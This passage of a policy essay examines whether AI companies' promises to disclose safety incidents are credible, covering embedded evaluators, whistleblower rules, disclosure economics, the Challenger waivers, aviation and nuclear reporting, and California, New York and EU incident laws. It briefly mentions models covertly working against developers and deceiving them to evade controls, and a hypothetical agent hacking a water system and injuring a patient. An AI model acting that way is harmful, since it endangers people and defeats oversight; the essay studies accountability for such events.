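An executive can still sign without knowing the facts, and may even prefer not to ask. To make that harder, the statement could list the records that staff checked, the number of cases that employees raised and the number still under investigation. That last number would be particularly useful at OpenAI, where a large investigation has no publication deadline, because readers would at least know that the company had unpublished cases.

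Records held by a third party raise q, because the organisation can no longer lose or rewrite them. Anthropic's published safety goals include keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by staff and models. That goal does not require an outsider to hold a copy. Anthropic could protect its secrets by giving a third party only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file.

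The volume of records is a harder problem than secrecy. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, for which three researchers had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

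Nobody has to read every record when it is added to a secure archive. The archive becomes useful once a victim or former employee raises a suspicion and investigators know where to look. It can't help with events that the company never recorded.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work within a company can raise q more directly, because they may see an event that the company would prefer to hide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The first step in his plan was to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their role as verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and reporting incidents. Such an evaluator could check whether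 a company was keeping a disclosure promise.

Anthropic chose on its own to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also give evaluators such access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

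Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

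OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold some information |
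| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

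The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but observed that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might come across an incident that OpenAI failed to publish, but finding one is not part of the job, so the arrangement probably does little to make OpenAI's disclosure promises more believable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

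One of Apollo's terms could be useful elsewhere. Zvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that OpenAI had information it would not confirm.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right that a small team would miss a great deal, even with good access. But evaluators don't need to find most hidden events to change the company's decision. Suppose that D is 100, P is 400 and an event has a 15 percent chance of coming out by other means. Silence then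 costs 75 on average, less than announcing. If evaluators independently have a 10 percent chance of finding the event and making it public, q rises to 23.5 percent and silence costs 117.5 on average, more than announcing.

The weakness of AI testing is also less of a problem here than it may seem, because an evaluator can check a disclosure promise by comparing what happened inside the company with what the company published. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often fail to predict how AI systems will behave in the real world. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to test models rigorously. Checking a disclosure promise still takes access, but it doesn't require predicting a model's behavior, so it is closer to ordinary auditing.

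Another problem is that an evaluator that depends on a company for money may hesitate to embarrass it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from January 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but the developers will still commission the auditors. The law may therefore stop companies from avoiding audits but still let them influence who carries them out.

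### Protected staff and forfeited money

Employees often know about an incident before any evaluator does, so protecting those who report it raises q. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, and lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example. Employees may also report to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. But the policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. An employee who learned that OpenAI had secretly relaxed a safeguard could safely tell the attorney general, who might never make it public. The policy therefore raises the chance that an authority finds out more than the chance that the public does.

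Anthropic has a reporting policy that includes an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the reporting policy seems to let outside evaluators use the channel too, but does not cover every kind of misconduct.

Written protections may not reassure employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

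A company can reduce this fear by stating in advance what employees may tell evaluators. Anthropic says that, except for a few listed categories, its staff can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. An employee who follows that rule has less reason to fear a later dispute over what was confidential.

A company could also deposit money and forfeit it if an arbitrator found that the company had hidden an incident. This would raise P directly. If the plant has a 20 percent chance of exposure and announcing would cost 100, the total penalty must exceed 400. If reputational damage would account for 150 of that, the deposit must exceed 250.

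Large forfeits would give companies a strong reason to dispute whether the trigger had been met. In AI this would often be easy, since Anthropic found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The forfeit would work better if it depended on something simple, such as a missing monthly statement or a statement that later proved false. A large forfeit could also discourage a company that had stayed silent from coming forward later, so the contract could reduce the payment for a company that confessed before anyone else revealed the event.

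### How to tell that a promise caused a disclosure

When a company announces an incident after promising to do so, it may have done so only because it expected the news to come out anyway. The best evidence that the promise mattered would be a damaging announcement about an event that outsiders did not know about and were unlikely to discover. Anthropic's admission in 2024 that it had run some evaluations three days late meets only part of this test. Outsiders would probably never have found out, but the admission did the company very little harm.

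Cases close to the disclosure threshold could better test whether a promise affects what a company discloses. If a plant has promised to announce any reading above 100 degrees, and it regularly announces readings of 101 but not of 99, the promise probably explains the difference, because outsiders are about equally likely to discover either reading. Comparing a company's disclosures before and after a promise is less reliable, because a scandal can lead to both a new promise and more press scrutiny, which could itself increase disclosure.

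OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show how hard it can be to separate the effect of a promise from that of other pressures. Altman made his pledge on 12 September, and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary accord on outside evaluation on 29 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the agreements. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord but, as Zvi points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

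Internal records could settle some of these cases. Messages showing that managers wanted to keep an incident quiet until a colleague reminded them of the promise would be strong evidence that the promise mattered. The same records might also reveal incidents that the company never announced, which would have to be counted to work out how often it kept its promise.

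## The case that the promise fails when disclosure is costly

Sceptics expect that if someone inspected a company's internal records, the incidents missing from its public announcements would mostly be serious ones. In their view, managers could make the promise honestly and still find respectable reasons to stay silent once an announcement would harm the company.

### Why serious events are the most tempting to hide

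A company loses less by announcing an event than by hiding it only when the probability of exposure exceeds D/(D + P), where D is the loss from announcing and P is the penalty for concealment. Suppose P is 100 for the chemical plant, whatever it hides.

| Event | Cost of announcing | Exposure probability above which announcing is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reading slightly above the limit | 20 | 0.17 |
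| A steam burn | 100 | 0.50 |
| A toxic release that reaches the town | 400 | 0.80 |

If each event has a 30 percent chance of becoming public, the plant saves money by announcing the high reading and hiding the other two. The townspeople would then receive regular, candid notices about small exceedances and might reasonably take them as a sign of honesty, even though the plant was hiding everything that could hurt them.

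The penalty for concealment can't keep growing with the severity of the event, because a company can't pay more than it owns and can lose its reputation only once. If an honest announcement would already ruin the plant, the penalty can add little to the loss. The problem would disappear if the penalty always grew with the event. If P were always four times D, for example, the company would expect to lose less by announcing whenever the probability of exposure exceeded 0.20, however bad the event.

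The formula also leaves out the value of delay. A company about to raise money or release a product may prefer bad news in six months to bad news today, even if it is sure the news will come out.

### What outsiders can learn from silence

The argument that outsiders can infer bad news from an organisation's silence works only if they know it has something to report. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied what happens when they don't.

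Suppose the plant's highest monthly reading is again 90, 95, 100, 105 or 110 degrees, each equally likely, but the recorder fails in half of all months. The townspeople can't tell whether a silent plant has a broken recorder or a bad reading. If the plant hides readings of 105 and 110, then in 100 months it will be silent 50 times because the recorder failed and 20 times because the reading was high. The average temperature over those 70 months is about 102 degrees. A plant with a reading of 105 therefore looks better if it stays silent, while a plant with a reading of 100 looks better if it publishes. The unravelling stops there, with the two worst readings still hidden. If the recorder failed in only one month in ten, silence would look more suspicious and the plant would hide only 110.

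Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, had shown in 1983 that a cost of publishing can also stop the unravelling, even when everyone knows that the organisation has a figure. Suppose the plant loses as much goodwill by publishing as it would from a reading three degrees higher, perhaps because publication reveals something useful to rivals. If the plant hides only readings of 105 and 110, the town assumes an average of 107.5. A plant with a reading of 105 is then better off staying silent, because publishing would leave it as badly off as if the town believed the reading was 108.

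Incidents are harder still to infer from silence, because often nothing has happened. Suppose the plant has a 10 percent chance of an incident each month and detects half of its incidents. An honest plant announces the incidents it detects, so it is silent in 95 percent of months. These include the 5 percent of months in which an incident goes undetected, so the chance of an incident in a silent month is 5.3 percent (5/95). If the plant hides everything, every month is silent and the chance is 10 percent. The townspeople therefore learn little from a silent month about whether they are safe, and even less about whether the plant is honest. If they first thought the plant equally likely to be honest or to hide everything, a silent month should lower their estimate of the chance that it is honest only from 50 to 49 percent.

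A year of silence would lower the chance that the plant is honest to 35 percent, since an honest plant would probably have announced an incident by then. But the townspeople can only draw this inference if they know that incidents happen in about one month in ten. Nobody has a reliable figure for a new technology, so a long silence could equally mean that the organisation is safe.

### Cyber-attacks that companies kept quiet

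The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested Dye's theory on American public companies and summarised their results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Cyber-attacks suit such a test because investors can rarely discover them on their own. The companies' obligation was also stronger than a voluntary promise, because guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, required them to disclose attacks that did material damage.

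The researchers collected 276 attacks from 2010 to 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. They excluded 86 attacks that the companies described as immaterial and compared the rest.

| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it and outsiders discovered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
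| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average fall in share price over about three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average fall over a month | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Average severity on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The researchers concluded that companies hide the more severe attacks and announce the milder ones. Share prices fell more for the hidden attacks. This could partly be because investors were punishing the concealment, but the researchers tried to adjust for that and still found a difference. The hidden attacks also scored higher on a severity scale that does not depend on share prices, but that difference was small and statistically weak.

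The 47 withheld attacks include only those that eventually came out. An attack with millions of victims is presumably harder to keep secret than one with a few hundred, so the attacks that stayed secret may have been milder on average. The study is therefore good evidence that companies hid some serious attacks, but weaker evidence about how serious a typical hidden attack is.

The researchers also estimated how likely investors must think a hidden attack is before a manager will disclose one. They assumed that disclosed attacks range evenly from harmless ones to the worst that a manager would still announce. The average disclosed loss is 0.72 percent of the share price over a month, so the worst is twice that, or 1.44 percent. A manager facing a loss of that size does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent. Silence lowers the share price by the average hidden loss, 3.56 percent,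 multiplied by the probability that investors already give to a hidden attack. This equals 1.44 percent when the probability is about 40 percent. If investors think a hidden attack is less likely than that, a manager facing a 1.44 percent loss does better to stay silent.

This probability measures what investors suspect while the company is silent. The exposure probability, the chance that someone will discover the attack later, is separate, and Dye's model does not include it. In practice the two are related, because suspicious investors ask more questions. Many of the companies' disclosures came only after someone else had revealed the attack. The retailer Target, for example, confirmed its breach after customers and credit card companies had made it known.

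### Keeping a promise without disclosing anything

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies that don't disclose an attack most often say it was immaterial, which exempts it from the disclosure rule. The researchers suspect that the real reason is usually fear of the lawsuits that almost automatically follow a disclosure. Many of the companies' claims were probably fair, since the 86 attacks they called immaterial did less damage than those they disclosed. But outsiders could judge those claims only because the attacks had become public.

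AI developers can use definitions in a similar way. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. OpenAI may well have been right, but a safety report contains much of the evidence outsiders would need to check that claim. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

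An organisation can also avoid finding out that it has exceeded a limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's April 2025 framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adjusted with further training). When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, it also stopped testing models for persuasiveness before release. An AI safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because such tests are difficult before a model is in use. Even if he is right, OpenAI is now less likely to learn before release that a model is dangerously persuasive, and therefore less likely to disclose it.

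An organisation that tests less can even look safer while fully keeping its promise. If the chemical plant detected only a tenth of its incidents instead of half, it would make an announcement in one month out of a hundred instead of five.

The third way to escape the promise is to amend it. Critics raised this objection to OpenAI's competitor clause as soon as it appeared. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the clause signalled that none of the company's safety statements were "carved in stone", and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, saw a race to the bottom speeding up. OpenAI's answer is the conditions it attached to the clause, including the public acknowledgement, but Marcus's objection applies to those too, because OpenAI can rewrite them.

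The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The commentary objects especially to the policy's recurring standard that a developer should make a "strong argument" that it has guarded against a risk. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. It has also promised to report deviations from its policy. A company can easily tell that it has missed a fixed limit, but it may never conclude that its own argument was weak, and it would then have no deviation to report.

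Anthropic argued in its defence that rigid commitments can force a company into bad decisions, and that the world could end up less safe if it paused alone while less careful developers carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and worked on the rewrite, added that it is hard to write good rules for models that do not yet exist. The new policy also helps prevent quiet relaxations by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

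Karnofsky also argued that Anthropic's reports would be more honest once a bad finding no longer obliged the company to stop. Under the old policy, he wrote, the company would constantly have needed to argue that its models fell below a threshold or that its safeguards were sufficient. His account supports the sceptics, because it describes from the inside how a threshold with serious consequences puts pressure on the people who judge whether the organisation has met it. His remedy still has some merit. Staff can admit more easily that a model has crossed a threshold if they only have to report it, and even the critical commentary grants that the reports are more likely to be candid this way.

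### The waivers before the Challenger accident

People who redefine a trigger at least know there is something they want to avoid disclosing. In other cases, the people closest to the problem stop seeing that a limit has been exceeded. The best-documented example involves the space shuttle's booster rockets.

Each space shuttle booster consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The Presidential Commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger found that NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. They did not ground the shuttle or recommend a new joint.

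After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main ring in one booster's nozzle joint had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, more than twice the 0.070-inch maximum given by the latest analysis, and the gas had damaged the backup ring as well. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint. Formally, this barred every launch until NASA had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not happen again, but Mulloy then waived it for each flight that followed.

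NASA had waived the launch constraint six times by the time Challenger launched on 28 January 1986. A field joint, which connects two segments of a booster, failed in the right booster, and all seven crew members died. The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, but Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned in July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew.

A NASA rule should have brought the constraint to the attention of more senior managers. According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who approved the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the concern over the rings, but the Commission found no mention of the constraint in the briefing documents for any flight. The constraint had also disappeared from the tracking system by the time of the launch. Thiokol had asked NASA in December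 to close the problem, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission asked a Thiokol engineer why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Someone at NASA marked the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy called an error.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because each safe return persuaded managers that they could lower their standards a little further. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from this case, at first thought it was ordinary misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the original documents. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that the apparent rule violations she chose to study in detail had complied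 with NASA's rules. In her account, each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard changed greatly without anyone deciding to change it.

If Vaughan is right, the case is worse for disclosure promises than deliberate misconduct would have been. A penalty can deter a manager who knows he is hiding something, but not one who sincerely regards the damage as normal, because he does not think there is anything to disclose.

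Scott Sagan, a political scientist, made a more general case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested two theories about dangerous technologies against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. The first holds that organisations can run such technologies with very few accidents if leaders make safety a priority, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The second, which follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Sagan found more support for the second.

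Part of his explanation was political. Groups within an organisation have their own interests, and those who would be blamed for a near miss have reason to play it down or leave it out of their reports. Leaders then learn less from mistakes than they think. On this view, a chief executive can sincerely promise disclosure and still fail to deliver it, because subordinates never tell the executive what happened.

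### How defenders of the promise reply

Defenders can answer the argument about severity by pointing out that serious events usually have more witnesses. Suppose three people know about the plant's slightly high reading and sixty know about the toxic release, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing what they know. The chance of exposure is then about 14 percent for the reading and 95 percent for the release. With a penalty of 100, the plant would hide the reading and announce the release, the opposite of what sceptics predict. But colleagues' decisions to talk are not independent. If the plant has just fired someone for talking, all sixty may keep quiet.

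The cyber-attack study also offers some encouraging evidence. Companies that disclosed attacks had more financial analysts following them than companies that withheld them, about 14 on average compared with 10, and had stronger internal controls. This fits the view that scrutiny makes disclosure more likely, although such companies may differ in other ways too. Clear triggers for disclosure seem to help as well. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyber-attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it than when the decision depended more on their own discretion. This later study measured trading, not whether companies disclosed more attacks, so it supports the defenders only indirectly.

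Managers may also overestimate the cost of announcing. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fell when companies disclosed their first hack, but that the market's reaction was short-lived. A manager who knew this might put D lower. But the paper also found effects on company policies for up to five years, so the total cost may be larger than the brief fall in share prices suggests.

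Better detection makes silence much less ambiguous. If an honest plant detected 90 percent of its incidents instead of half and reported none, the chance that one had occurred would be only 1.1 percent. A plant that hid every incident would also look more suspicious. After a silent year, townspeople who had initially put the chance that it was honest at 50 percent should lower it to 24 percent. A promise to run certain tests, and to publish that they were run, would improve detection and make it harder for the organisation to avoid looking for incidents.

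Changing a definition or amending a promise also differs from hiding an incident because it usually leaves a public trace. Critics noticed the missing GPT-4.1 report and OpenAI's competitor clause within days, and they compared Anthropic's old and new policies almost line by line. The public may be unable to reverse such a change, but it learns that the promise is weaker. That helps little if the amendment comes just before an incident that the old promise would have covered, which is a reason to want a notice period.

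Defenders can use the Challenger case to argue about how to choose a trigger. The managers had come to accept the damage to the seals, so a promise to announce "unacceptable" damage would have failed. A promise to announce every waiver of a launch constraint would have required six announcements in about six months, whatever the managers thought of the risk. Those announcements would have reached people who had not grown used to burned O-rings, including NASA's senior officials. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. A sceptic could answer that Mulloy himself chose to impose the constraint, and might not have done so if he had known he would have to announce each waiver.

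## The case for reporting to authorities before the public

Mulloy might have reported the damaged seals in confidence to someone outside NASA even if the prospect of a public announcement would have stopped him from imposing the launch constraint. Supporters of the third view of disclosure promises expect people to report more often and more candidly when nobody punishes them or publicises their reports. They also argue that publishing some details of an incident would help attackers, and that an authority with reports from every company can spot patterns that no single company would see.

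Confidentiality could give the chemical plant a reason to report its toxic release. Announcing the release publicly would cost the plant 400. Silence costs only 150 on average, because there is a 30 percent chance of exposure, which would bring the same cost of 400 plus a penalty of 100 for concealment. Telling an inspector in confidence might cost only 20, in staff time and awkward questions. The release could still become public some other way, which adds 120 on average, but the plant would no longer risk the penalty. The total of 140 is slightly less than the cost of silence.

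In general, a company is better off reporting confidentially than staying silent if the loss from the report itself is smaller than the probability of exposure multiplied by the penalty for concealment (here, 20 against 30). The damage that the news would do doesn't affect the choice, because the plant runs the same risk of public exposure either way. A company would then have as much reason to report a disaster as a minor lapse, which would answer the sceptics' argument about severity. But this holds only if the inspector keeps the secret and doesn't punish serious events more heavily. If reporting the release also brought a fine of 50, the plant would be better off staying silent.

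### Confidential reporting in aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Crews were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

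Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and the FAA can still record that the person broke a rule.

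NASA receives about 100,000 reports in a typical recent year and has received more than two million in all. These numbers show that people use the system, but not what share of their mistakes they report. NASA publishes many of the reports without names in a searchable database, so the public can read what went wrong without learning who was responsible. It also produces a monthly newsletter and alerts the FAA and others to hazards such as a confusing chart or runway marking.

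The American nuclear industry also missed a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of it. Later in 1979, the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share such lessons.

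Joseph Rees (1994), a scholar of regulation, studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Inspection teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO gives the rating to the plant's owner, not the public, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare. Rees thought embarrassment in front of their peers gave them a strong reason to improve. INPO also collects reports of events from all the plants, warns other plants about any that could recur, and checks on later visits that they have acted on the warning.

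Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period, including those on what plants must report.

Rees also described how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. Private criticism evidently worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant.

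### Details that could help an attacker

Reports about AI can be more dangerous to publish than reports of pilots' mistakes, which are mostly of no use to anyone who wants to cause a crash. An account of how a model got past its safeguards might help someone else do the same. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be open with the public about their safety practices, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They said they should still share fuller details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

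*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* suggests that, for security, a company could tell the public whether its protections meet its commitments and tell only the government which measures it uses. According to the paper, secrecy is less promising for the location of a large computing cluster, since satellite images already reveal some of the power supply and the largest sites are becoming hard to hide.

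Publishing an incident is dangerous mainly when it reveals the method, and often only until someone fixes the weakness. The public can usually learn that an incident happened, when it happened and whom it harmed without helping an attacker. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw customarily tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. The risk of helping attackers therefore justifies delay and redaction more than permanent secrecy.

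### What the law requires of AI developers

Until recently, AI developers could mostly choose whether to tell governments about dangerous models. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify the American government if a model needed more than the company's standard protections. Google DeepMind said it "aimed" to share information about models that posed a serious risk it had not dealt with. The institute found no such pledge from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

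The law now requires some of these reports. As of December 2026, California's law is in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply in other ways.

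| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk | The same as California | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
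| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
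| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary, from January 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports |

The American triggers are narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of a model's weights requires a report only if it leads to death or injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

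In both states, the fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders may not know which companies qualify. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify in late January 2026. New York will publish a list of large developers that register there.

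A fine of $1 million gives such a company little reason to report. If concealment has a 30 percent chance of being exposed, the fine alone makes reporting worthwhile only if the report and any investigation that follows cost less than $300,000. In Europe, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, which would raise that threshold to $180 million. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty for concealment under all three regimes.

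These rules offer confidentiality but, unlike the aviation system, no immunity. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but they let the receiving office share them with other parts of government. In New York, the office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

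Both states treat relaxing a safety limit differently from an incident. If a large developer makes a material change to its published safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also faces a fine if it doesn't follow its own framework. The public therefore has a right to know when a developer has rewritten a safety limit, but not when it has ignored one or when an incident has followed.

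### One incident under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a large developer sells a model in California, New York and the European Union. On 1 March 2027, an agent that its staff have left running breaks into a European water company's control system and cuts off a town's water for two days. A hospital patient on dialysis is seriously harmed. On 3 March, the developer's engineers discover what the agent did, learn about the patient and shut the agent down. For this example, the outage is assumed to be serious enough to trigger the Code's two-day deadline.

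| Date | Who learns what |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March 2027 | The town and the water company know that the supply has failed, but not why |
| 3 March | The developer knows that its agent was responsible |
| By 5 March | The European AI Office receives a first report |
| By 6 March | New York's office receives a report |
| By 18 March | California's Office of Emergency Services receives a report |
| 1 January 2028 | Lawmakers in California and New York are due to receive anonymised summaries |

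The European authorities would also receive updates every four weeks until the developer had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. There is no deadline for telling the town the cause. None of the three reporting duties requires the developer to tell the water company or the patient, although other laws might. OpenAI has voluntarily promised to alert affected organisations, which these rules do not require.

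A resident who read the American summaries ten months later might find a line about one loss-of-control incident with an injury, but could not be sure which incident it described. If California's office had not finished reviewing the case by then, its summary would not include the incident until January 2029.

The deadlines depend on when each count starts. Suppose the developer's lawyers say it discovered the incident only on 10 March, when an internal review confirmed the engineers' findings. California's deadline would arguably move to 25 March, but New York's would not change, because its count starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a similar rule in Europe, where reasonable suspicion that a model caused the disruption is enough to start the count.

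If the agent had still been active on 3 March and had put lives in imminent danger, both states would have required the developer to report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York would also have required a separate report to its AI office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

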